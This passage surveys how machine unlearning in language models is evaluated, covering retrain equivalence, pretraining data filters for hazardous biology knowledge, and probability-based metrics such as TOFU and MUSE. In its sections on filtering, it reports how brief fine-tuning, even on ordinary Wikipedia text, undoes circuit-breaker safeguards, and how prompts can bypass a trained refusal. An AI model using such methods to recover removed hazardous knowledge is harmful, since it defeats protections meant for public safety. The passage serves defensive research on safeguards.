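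A retrained model can also learn the forgotten material from paraphrases and commentary in its training data, which some benchmarks include deliberately. In *MUSE* (2024), one forget set consists of the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set contains pages about them from a fan wiki. A model retrained without the novels can still learn the characters and plot from the wiki, so it is a poor reference for how a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter would behave.

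The same problem arises with images. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, warn that removing random classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may leave similar classes that teach the retrained model much the same visual features. An unlearning method that changes the original model little could then appear to succeed. They propose removing classes that resemble those in the test tasks, which should make the retrained model's features differ more from the original's.

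### Where the forget set sat in training

Where the forget set appears in training affects how much of it remains in the original model. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted single batches of text partway through training. The model's loss on a batch fell sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then drifted back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. An original model that had forgotten the batch this way would pass this test without any unlearning. Repetition makes the effect last longer. Benchmark questions that they inserted 144 times early in training still had a detectable effect roughly 150 billion tokens later.

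Position also affects what an unlearning method does to the model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study models that learn the same datasets in different orders. Their standard, retrain equivalence, requires the unlearned model U and the retrained model M to make nearly the same predictions on m test inputs x₁, …, xₘ:

d(U, M) = (1/m) × Σ ‖Pred(U, xᵢ) − Pred(M, xᵢ)‖² ≤ ε

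Here ε is the largest acceptable average squared difference, not the ε of (ε, δ)-unlearning. The standard compares the outputs of two particular models, so it is weaker than a guarantee about all possible weights.

The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Training has two stages, one on dataset A and one on dataset B. Each stage fits its own dataset, with a penalty for moving far from the weights the previous stage produced. One model trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A. Because their second stages start from different weights, the two models almost certainly end up different. In the simplest case, A is the forget set and B is the retain set, so both models have the same retraining target, a model trained on B alone.

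Both models now undergo gradient ascent on the forget set, which has k examples with inputs X and correct outputs y. With step size η, each step changes the weights θ to

θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y, because both models unlearn the same answers. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

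where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In every direction that the forget examples cover, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1. In the other directions nothing changes.

The gap grows because each ascent step is proportional to the model's current error, so the model further from the right answer is pushed away from it more. Suppose there is a single forget example with correct output 1, and the step size multiplies the error by 1.1 at each step. If one model starts with a prediction of 0.90 and the other with 0.95, the gap is 0.05. After 10 steps the predictions are 0.74 and 0.87, and after 30 steps they are −0.74 and 0.13. The gap grows by 10% per step and reaches 0.87. Ordinary training with a small enough step instead shrinks both errors and brings the models together.

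For general test data, Yu and colleagues prove that after enough steps

d ≥ C × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where d is now the distance between the two unlearned models, and C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference. If both models were within ε of the retrained model, they could be at most 4ε apart, because d measures squared distance. Once the bound passes 4ε, at least one of them has missed the target.

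The theorem does not rule out that some models match the retrained model. In the example, suppose the retrained model predicts 0.50. The first model reaches 0.50 after about 17 steps, when the second is still at 0.75. The second needs about 24 steps. A developer could stop each model at the right step, but only by knowing its history or having the retrained model for comparison. With many forget examples, the errors in different directions grow at different rates, so there may be no right step.

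### The same four datasets in different orders

Language models are not linear, so Yu and colleagues tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last. The other three datasets kept the same order, so retraining without the refusals would follow the same recipe in all four cases. They then ran one epoch of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO (a simplified NPO) on each of the 20 resulting models.

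The table shows how much the average log-probability of 21 refusal phrases fell after gradient ascent, so a higher number means more forgetting. The step size was smaller for the two largest models, so comparisons are safest within a row.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
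| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Every model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last, and in Qwen 14B the refusals even became more likely. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. It appears in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions involve SimNPO. One possible cause is that training usually ends with very small steps, which may fit the last dataset especially closely. The effect appeared under two step-size schedules, but both shrink the steps towards the end, so this does not rule out that explanation.

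Training order also changed how much unlearning damaged other abilities. The researchers measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after unlearning. For Qwen 14B under gradient ascent, the change ranged from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of 22.5, depending only on when the model had learned the refusals. For Llama 13B, the spread was 24 points. For two of the Llama models, pairs of versions started with nearly identical predictions but still diverged, so matching scores before unlearning is not enough to remove the effect of training history.

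A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one phrasing of an unsafe answer also suppressed another. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned two phrasings and a refusal in each of the six possible orders. Gradient ascent on one phrasing suppressed both phrasings only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted phrasing first. In the other four, the alternative phrasing survived.

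These experiments are weaker evidence against retrain equivalence than the theorem, because Yu and colleagues did not compare the unlearned models with a retrained one. They argue that models that end up far apart cannot all match the same target, which is true if the differences are larger than the tolerance and the variation between retraining runs. They repeated the unlearning with four random seeds only for Qwen 1.5B, and those results were consistent at first but varied more with further steps. The unlearning targeted a habit of refusing, and facts may behave differently.

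### Retraining as a target and as a yardstick

The impossibility result covers only methods that rely solely on gradients computed on the forget set. It does not cover methods that also train on retained data, that prepare for deletion during the original training, or that come with a proof based on stronger assumptions. RMU, for example, is not covered because it also uses harmless text. According to Yu and colleagues, a method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and guaranteeing retrain equivalence.

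A developer who applies plain gradient ascent to a model of unknown history therefore has no guarantee that the result will match a retrained model. Adding retained data may help, but the amount needed can grow with the variety of what the model has learned. Yu and colleagues suggest that the field may instead have to give up retrain equivalence as the goal.

A retrained model still works as a reference. The theorem defines failure by distance from a retrained model, and a researcher can measure that distance however the unlearned model was produced. But the retrained model has to keep the original's order of training stages. If the original learned instructions, then authors, then mathematics, a reference model that learned mathematics first may differ for reasons unrelated to the forget set. A good score also applies only to the training order tested. Most benchmarks put the forget set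 last, where Yu and colleagues found forgetting slowest, so a step size tuned on such a benchmark could do far more damage to a model that learned the same material earlier.

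## What models trained on filtered data still know about hazardous subjects

A filtered model is a useful reference for a hazardous subject only if somebody has measured what it still knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, reports the fullest public measurement.

### The filters and the training recipe

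O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same design and settings, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. The last 50 billion, used in the annealing phase, mixed web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instruction-following exercises. One model trained on all the data, and the others trained on filtered versions of it.

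Filtering had up to two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from the biology papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark. The second ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless in the training data.

- The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing.
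- The weak filter treated the pretraining data in the same way but sent the flagged annealing documents to the classifier, so it removed only 4.96% of those.
- An extra-weak filter used the classifier throughout, with a lenient threshold, and removed 0.94% and 2.02%.

Training the filtered models on 550 billion tokens took slightly more than one pass through their smaller corpora, so some of their text was repeated where the unfiltered model's was new. In the weak filter's annealing phase, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

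The filters removed a lot of harmless text. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but at best 58% of what it flagged was hazardous. Even the weak filter discarded a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a page about a cancelled basketball tournament. A reference model trained without so much harmless text could also be worse at ordinary biology, which would make an unlearned model look too knowledgeable by comparison. However, the overall damage seems small. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weak-filter model 44.8% and the strong-filter model 43.2%.

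### Why 25% is the wrong floor

Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options without the question.

On the full set, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the weak-filter model 41.2% and the strong-filter model 39.9%. Both filtered models did worse than always picking the longest answer, which scores 46% and requires no knowledge of biology. The residual fraction is almost meaningless here because it depends so heavily on the floor. For the strong-filter model, it is 0.54 with a floor of 25% (random guessing) and −0.90 with a floor of 46%. Neither floor is right, because the models neither guess at random nor always pick the longest answer.

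O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they dropped the 405 questions that all three larger models had answered correctly from the options alone. The remaining 868 form the robust multiple-choice subset. This step probably removed some questions that test real knowledge, along with those that can be answered by shortcuts. On the dropped questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strong-filter model 49.1%, a gap of 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the questions that remained. If the dropped questions tested only exam technique, filtering biology out of the training data should hardly have changed the scores on them. More likely, a model with some knowledge of virology can often recognize the one true statement among four, even without the question.

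Their second solution was a cloze test, in which the model never saw the options together. The researchers computed the log-probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, divided it by the answer's length in tokens, and took the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. The division keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. For example, a 10-token answer at −15 nats (−1.5 per token) scores higher than a 4-token answer at −8 nats (−2 per token). The test left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

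### The scores before any fine-tuning

The comparison also includes two versions of the unfiltered model that received safety training afterwards. Circuit breaking, which resembles RMU, trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while harmless text produces the same ones as before. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds deliberate disturbances to the activations during this process, so that the safeguard holds up against them. The model card, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives these scores:

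| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered + circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered + circuit breaking + LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

With this many questions, each hazard score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so the order of the weak and strong filters means little. The difference between the two formats matters more. With 25% as the reference score, the strong-filter model has a residual fraction of 0.58 on robust multiple choice and −0.05 on cloze, which means it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage by the first measure and none by the second.

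During annealing, the unfiltered model's robust multiple-choice score rose from 38.3% to 43.0%, while its cloze score barely changed, from 36.1% to 36.3%. The annealing data contained millions of instruction exercises, many of them multiple-choice, so the model may have become better at choosing between options without learning much more biology. But lack of practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues trained both the unfiltered and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice items, each gained about 2 points.

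Some of what remains may also be real knowledge from outside the filtered material. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's corpora for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model retrained without those corpora could therefore still answer many questions, especially about cybersecurity, so its accuracy probably wouldn't fall to 25%.

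When a filtered model is the reference, the result depends on both the filter and the test format. On the cloze test, the circuit-broken model without LAT has a residual fraction of −0.04 against the extra-weak filter, which looks like complete success, but 0.39 against the strong filter. On robust multiple choice, its residual fraction against the strong filter is −0.77, so it appears to know much less than the reference.

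These fractions are also fragile because the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of these subjects. Its scores are 7.6 and 11.9 points higher than the strong-filter model's, and both gaps are below the 15-point minimum that Khan and colleagues set for interpreting unlearning scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had far more training, scores 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% on the cloze test. A filtered and an unfiltered model trained as extensively would make a better pair.

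### A lower score with the knowledge still inside

In the table, circuit breaking with LAT looks better than either filter, with the lowest multiple-choice score and a tie for the lowest cloze score, but the filtered models scored lower after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for up to 10,000 steps on WMDP's biology papers, two passes totaling 305 million tokens. They report the scores as curves, without exact figures. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the experiments, all the models improved, the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training, and the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end.

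Because this attack uses biology papers, some of the improvement could be new learning. To avoid this problem, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. Both versions of circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the models again answered the hazardous questions. The filtered models' scores did not change after the same training, so the articles had not taught the relevant knowledge and the circuit-broken models must have had it already. The circuit-broken model that had scored 27% therefore still held the knowledge, while the filtered model that had scored 34% mostly lacked it.

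The filtered models' resistance is large only by comparison with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more, and they expect collecting good data to be the main obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50 for an attacker who already has the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made medical knowledge even harder to acquire than filtering alone does, by adding gradient ascent during pretraining.

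### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's biology corpus. The filtered model scored close to chance when it was given only the question (closed-book), and close to the unfiltered model when it was also given the abstract (open-book).

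Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book test, even though the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. This failure is useful protection, but it doesn't show that they knew less about the subject than the model that was only filtered. A model never trained on the subject could still have used the abstract, as the filtered model did. If an unlearned model fails such a test and a filtered model passes, the unlearning procedure has probably disrupted how the model processes the subject, which is typical of suppression. Every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book prompt.

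An evaluator who wants to know what the weights contain therefore has to switch off web search and keep relevant passages out of the prompt. An evaluator who wants to know what a product discloses has to give the model the search tools that users will have. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little in that case, because a user with a search tool could read the source directly. They also suggest that a developer running a filtered model on its own servers could give it access to a database of hazardous research only when it is working for trusted users.

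### False documents that raised the scores

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether adding false documents helps more than only filtering out true ones. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP biology papers in two ways. One version replaced technical names and numbers with wrong ones that a layperson would find plausible. The other replaced most of the content with muddled high-school cell biology. They mixed each version into the annealing data of a strong-filter model.

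The false documents slightly slowed the models' learning during the fine-tuning attacks, as measured by multiple-choice tests. They gave no improvement on the other tests and often raised the scores on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the text familiarized the models with biology vocabulary, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced no consistent set of false beliefs. Some true biology may also have got through, since Claude was instructed to leave common knowledge unchanged in the first version.

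If possible, the reference model for an unlearned model should be trained on text that uses the subject's vocabulary but leaves out the hazardous facts. Otherwise, part of the difference between the two models may come from familiarity with the words. The weak filter partly provides such text by adding harmless documents that contain blocklisted terms.

### Inferring what the filter removed

Even if a filter removes every statement of a fact, the remaining text may contain enough clues for a model to infer it. Suppose a filter removes every page that names Carmen Montenegro's genre but keeps reviews of her novels, each of which describes a story set in a past century. A model trained on those reviews could infer that she writes historical fiction.

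Treutlein and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned models on five tasks in which the training examples implied a fact without stating it. The models could then state the fact and combine it with other knowledge, without writing out any reasoning first. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even where putting the examples in the prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability to use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples the model sees later.

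These experiments show that models can infer facts across documents, but they make this easier than filtering would. The fine-tuning data are full of clues to the hidden fact, whereas in a filtered corpus the clues would be scattered among hundreds of billions of tokens. The strong-filter model's cloze score was no better than chance, which suggests that it inferred little of the missing biology, but that model had only 6.9 billion parameters and modest training. If larger models infer more, as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hints, a small filtered model sets too low a baseline for a large unlearned one. Knowledge that even a large filtered model would have inferred would then be mistaken for a failure of unlearning.

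A filtered model can also seem to have inferred a fact that was actually in its training data because the filter missed it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. It also notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, which a filter may let through. Researchers therefore have to search the retained text for a fact before concluding that a filtered model inferred it.

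O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In their tests on two smaller models from another group, filtering out toxic and harmful text made the models little more resistant to fine-tuning and more vulnerable to attacks that put examples in the prompt. A filtered model is therefore a doubtful reference for judging whether unlearning has removed such a tendency.

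Biological models offer a harder test of filtering, because related organisms have similar sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that fine-tuning Evo 2 on related viruses for just 50 steps taught it to predict the excluded viruses. They also report that, without fine-tuning, probes of Evo 2's activations predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as probes of an unfiltered model. They conclude that Evo 2 had the hazardous knowledge all along, despite the filtering.

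The second conclusion relies on a weak comparison, because the unfiltered model was ESM2-650M, which comes from another developer and reads proteins instead of DNA. Evo 2's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the measured effects, so the two models may have matched because both were poor at the task. The probes may also have picked up general regularities about mutations, which a model can learn from harmless organisms. Comparing Evo 2 with a version trained on the viruses as well would show how much the filter had removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* makes that kind of comparison between filtered and unfiltered protein models of the same size. One of its filters also removes the relatives of viral proteins, so the model has less to generalize from.

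### What developers report about their own filters

Most leading AI companies do some filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but few publish evidence of what it achieves. The model card for OpenAI's open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), states that the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues list similar statements, including those in Google's report on Gemma 3 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. None of the developers on the list explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because of concerns about copyright.

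A later example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes how the model's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and ran an automatic filter to detect, remove or redact content. They left detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The report's account of the filtering does not compare the model with an unfiltered one. Statements like these are evidence that a developer ran a filter, but not of what the model knows.

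A filter can do well on labelled documents and still fail to reduce what a model knows. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers built at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they used a prompted classifier as a second check on a smaller one, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

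They could detect this because they trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Each pair had the same number of training examples, since the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they did not have to repeat text. With their best filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points, while the tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop. They describe this as a reduction of 33% relative to the random baseline:

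(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the floor, which is the score a model would get without knowing the subject. The 2.9-point drop is only 9% of the raw score. But if an ignorant model could reach 30% through shortcuts alone, the filter removed 2.9 of the 3.7 points above the floor, or 78%. Chen and colleagues used WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so the true floor may well be above the 25% expected from random guessing, but finding it requires the score of a model known to lack the subject.

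Their comparison supports the claim that, at this model size, the filter caused the score to drop by about 3 points, far more than the margin of error. It does not show that the filtered model lacks the knowledge, because even the unfiltered model answered only a third of the questions correctly. It also does not show how hard the knowledge would be to restore, since Chen and colleagues leave fine-tuning tests to future work.

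## Comparing output probabilities with a reference model

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how close the model came to giving a different one. Output probabilities contain that information, and researchers measure how far an unlearned model's probabilities are from a reference model's in several ways. These measures give different results for a model that refuses, one that produces gibberish and one that still knows the answer.

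### The likelihood of a single answer

The simplest measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right answer, −ln P(a | q). An answer with probability 0.285 has an NLL of 1.26 nats, and less likely answers have higher NLLs. If the unlearned model has a lower NLL than the retrained model, which was never trained on the answer, some knowledge may remain. If its NLL is higher, the unlearned model has overshot, making the right answer less likely than it is for the retrained model.

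As in the linear-regression example, gradient ascent overshoots unless the developer knows when to stop. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing-targets problem, because the developer doesn't know the retrained model's loss on each example. On the news articles in *MUSE*, gradient ascent cut the model's score for knowledge of the forget set to 0, and its score on the retain set also fell to 0. The retrained model scored 33.1 out of 100 on the forget set.

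Negative log-likelihood (NLL) varies a lot between retrained models. Cho and colleagues asked three models retrained with different seeds, and several unlearned models, about the profession of a fictitious TOFU author's father. The table shows the NLL, in nats, of four answers to which retrained model A assigned high probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) here trains the model to prefer a refusal.

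| The father is ... | Retrained A | Retrained B | Retrained C | Gradient ascent | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 1856 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| a respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2112 | 29.9 | 20.6 |
| a dietitian | 3.4 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 1736 | 25.9 | 16.1 |
| an accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 1608 | 25.2 | 13.8 |

Retrained models A and C differ by 7.2 nats on "a dietitian", a factor of more than 1,000 in probability, so a gap of a few nats on one answer may be only retraining noise. The unlearned models are outside that range on every answer in the table. A model that has never read about the father still gives several professions a fair probability, unlike these unlearned models.

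### KL divergence between whole distributions

The NLL of one answer leaves open what the model would produce instead. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes all possible outputs into account. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum covers every output x. This is the average number of nats by which P makes its own outputs more likely than Q does. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and KL(P‖Q) usually differs from KL(Q‖P).

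Suppose that only three answers to the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre are possible, and that a developer has trained the original model to refuse:

| Model | Historical fiction (right) | Romance (wrong) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Retrained | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Refusing | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The divergence of the refusing model from the retrained one is

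KL(refusing‖retrained) = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.74) + 0.89 × ln(0.89/0.01) = −0.09 − 0.04 + 3.99 = 3.86 nats

The same calculation for each pair, in both directions, gives:

| P and Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing and original | 3.75 | 2.13 |
| Refusing and retrained | 3.86 | 3.37 |
| Original and retrained | 0.96 | 1.24 |

The refusing model is far from both the original and the retrained model, and it is farther from the retrained model than the original is. It still gives the right genre ten times the probability of the wrong one, as the original does. If a user finds a prompt that prevents the refusal and leaves the other two answers in the same proportion, the model will answer correctly 91% of the time.

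Distance from the original model therefore doesn't measure forgetting. A perfectly unlearned model would behave like the retrained one and be 1.24 nats from the original, while the refusing model is 3.75 nats away. Treating a larger distance as better forgetting would rank the refusing model above the retrained one. The original is a more sensible reference on the retain set, where behaviour should hardly change, and some unlearning methods penalise moving away from it there.

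The two directions of KL divergence are sensitive to different faults. Suppose a retrained model gives a person's telephone number a probability of one in a million, and an unlearned model behaves the same way except that it produces the number 5% of the time. KL(unlearned‖retrained) is 0.49 nats, because it weights each output by how often the unlearned model produces it. KL(retrained‖unlearned) is only 0.05 nats, because the retrained model almost never produces the number. The second direction is better at finding plausible guesses that the unlearned model has lost. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which tests classifiers, reports KL(unlearned‖retrained), the direction more sensitive to leaks.

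A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so researchers often compare next-token distributions at each position of a fixed text and average the results. Averaging can hide a large difference at the few tokens that depend on knowing the fact. In a 12-token sentence about Montenegro, perhaps only the token "Historical" does. If the divergence is 1.24 nats there and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.10. Because the text is fixed, the average also doesn't measure differences in other phrasings the model might have used.

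### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues wanted a measure that retrained models would pass despite the noise in their raw probabilities. They therefore compare right and wrong answers within each model before comparing the models. For each question they compute

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) / P(reworded right answer | q)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens in the answer. The average covers five wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote on the same template as the right one, for instance with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". The right answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

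Suppose the reworded right answer and each wrong answer are 10 tokens long, and their log-probabilities are −5 nats for the right answer and −8 nats for each wrong one. The probabilities per token are 0.61 and 0.45, so the truth ratio is 0.74. The right answer is 20 times as likely as each wrong one, but taking the tenth root of each probability makes the difference look modest.

Papers disagree about how to define and interpret the ratio. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) puts the right answer's probability in the numerator, so a higher value there means more knowledge. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) keeps TOFU's order and treats values closer to 1 as stronger forgetting. But a retrained model's ratio need not be 1. If most novelists with names like Montenegro's write romances, a model that knows nothing about Montenegro may give the wrong answer a higher probability than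 the right one, making the ratio greater than 1.

TOFU avoids choosing an ideal value by comparing the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic D is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8, compared with 55% of the retrained model's, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, D is 0.15. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is TOFU's "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 counts as indistinguishable from retraining. With n questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out to approximately

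p = 2 × e^(−nD²)

When the unlearned and retrained models differ by the same gap of 0.15, p is about 0.81 with 40 questions (two authors), 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. The unlearned model therefore passes the smallest test easily and fails the other two. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that forget quality measures whether a difference is detectable, not how large it is. A pass on 40 questions is weak evidence, and researchers who compare forget sets of different sizes should report D as well.

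The test passes models that should pass. Maini and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of TOFU, using questions that neither model had seen, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a model trained on all of TOFU with one trained on 90%, the p-value on the remaining 10% was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The test can also pass models that should fail. A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and pair forget quality with a score for general usefulness. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports that when a 3-billion-parameter model had to forget two authors, only one competing method passed (p = 0.58), and it had reduced the model to gibberish.

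An unlearned model can also match a retrained model's overall distribution without matching it on each question. Suppose the retrained model happens to guess 20 of 400 answers well, and the unlearned model still remembers 20 different ones. If the two sets of ratios are otherwise the same, the test finds no difference and misses the 20 facts the unlearned model remembers.

The wording of the scored answers can matter even more. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn 1% of TOFU, and recorded forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so that 0 is the ideal. Measured on paraphrased answers, forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still reproduced answers from the forget set. For example, when asked about the parents of the fictitious author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, it repeated word for word the original sentence giving their occupations, florist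 and game developer. Measured on the original answers, forget quality was −31.05, so unlearning had affected the paraphrases more than the sentences it was meant to remove.

A value of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model still failed the test, and it would be a mistake to take the improvement as progress. The figure of −31.05 cannot be the logarithm of an exact p-value, because with 40 questions per model that logarithm cannot fall below about −22.7, even if the two sets of ratios do not overlap at all. It is safer to read −31.05 only as a sign of a much worse match.

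The same test measures something different when the reference model changes. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) uses the model before unlearning as the reference and interprets a larger D as stronger forgetting. D keeps growing as the truth ratios move away from that model's, even after they have passed the retrained model's, so a model that overshoots the retrained model can score better than one that matches it.

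### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

The truth ratio requires someone to write questions and answers. *MUSE* instead uses a membership inference attack, Min-K% Prob, which scores a passage by the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, because passages from the training data tend to contain fewer very unlikely tokens. The attack tries to distinguish passages in the forget set from similar passages that were not in any of the models' training data.

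An AUC (area under the curve) summarizes how well it does. In MUSE, this is the probability that a randomly chosen forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. For news articles it was close to 0 for the original model, which found the forget passages more familiar almost every time, and 0.47 for the retrained model. The leakage score, here as a percentage, is

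PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Scores between −5 and 5 count as successful unlearning, large negative scores as too little, and large positive scores as too much. The original model scored −99.8.

Too much unlearning also leaks information. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 108.1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. An attacker could identify the forget passages almost perfectly by looking for text to which the model assigned abnormally low probability.

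Using the retrained model as the reference shifts the scale slightly. If the attack did no better than chance on the unlearned model, the AUC would be 0.50 and the score about 6, just outside the permitted range. The retrained model's AUC of 0.47 may reflect a small difference between the two sets of articles, so it is a better target than 0.50. But the range is narrow enough for random variation to matter. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can be sensitive to how researchers split the data and vary a lot between random samples.

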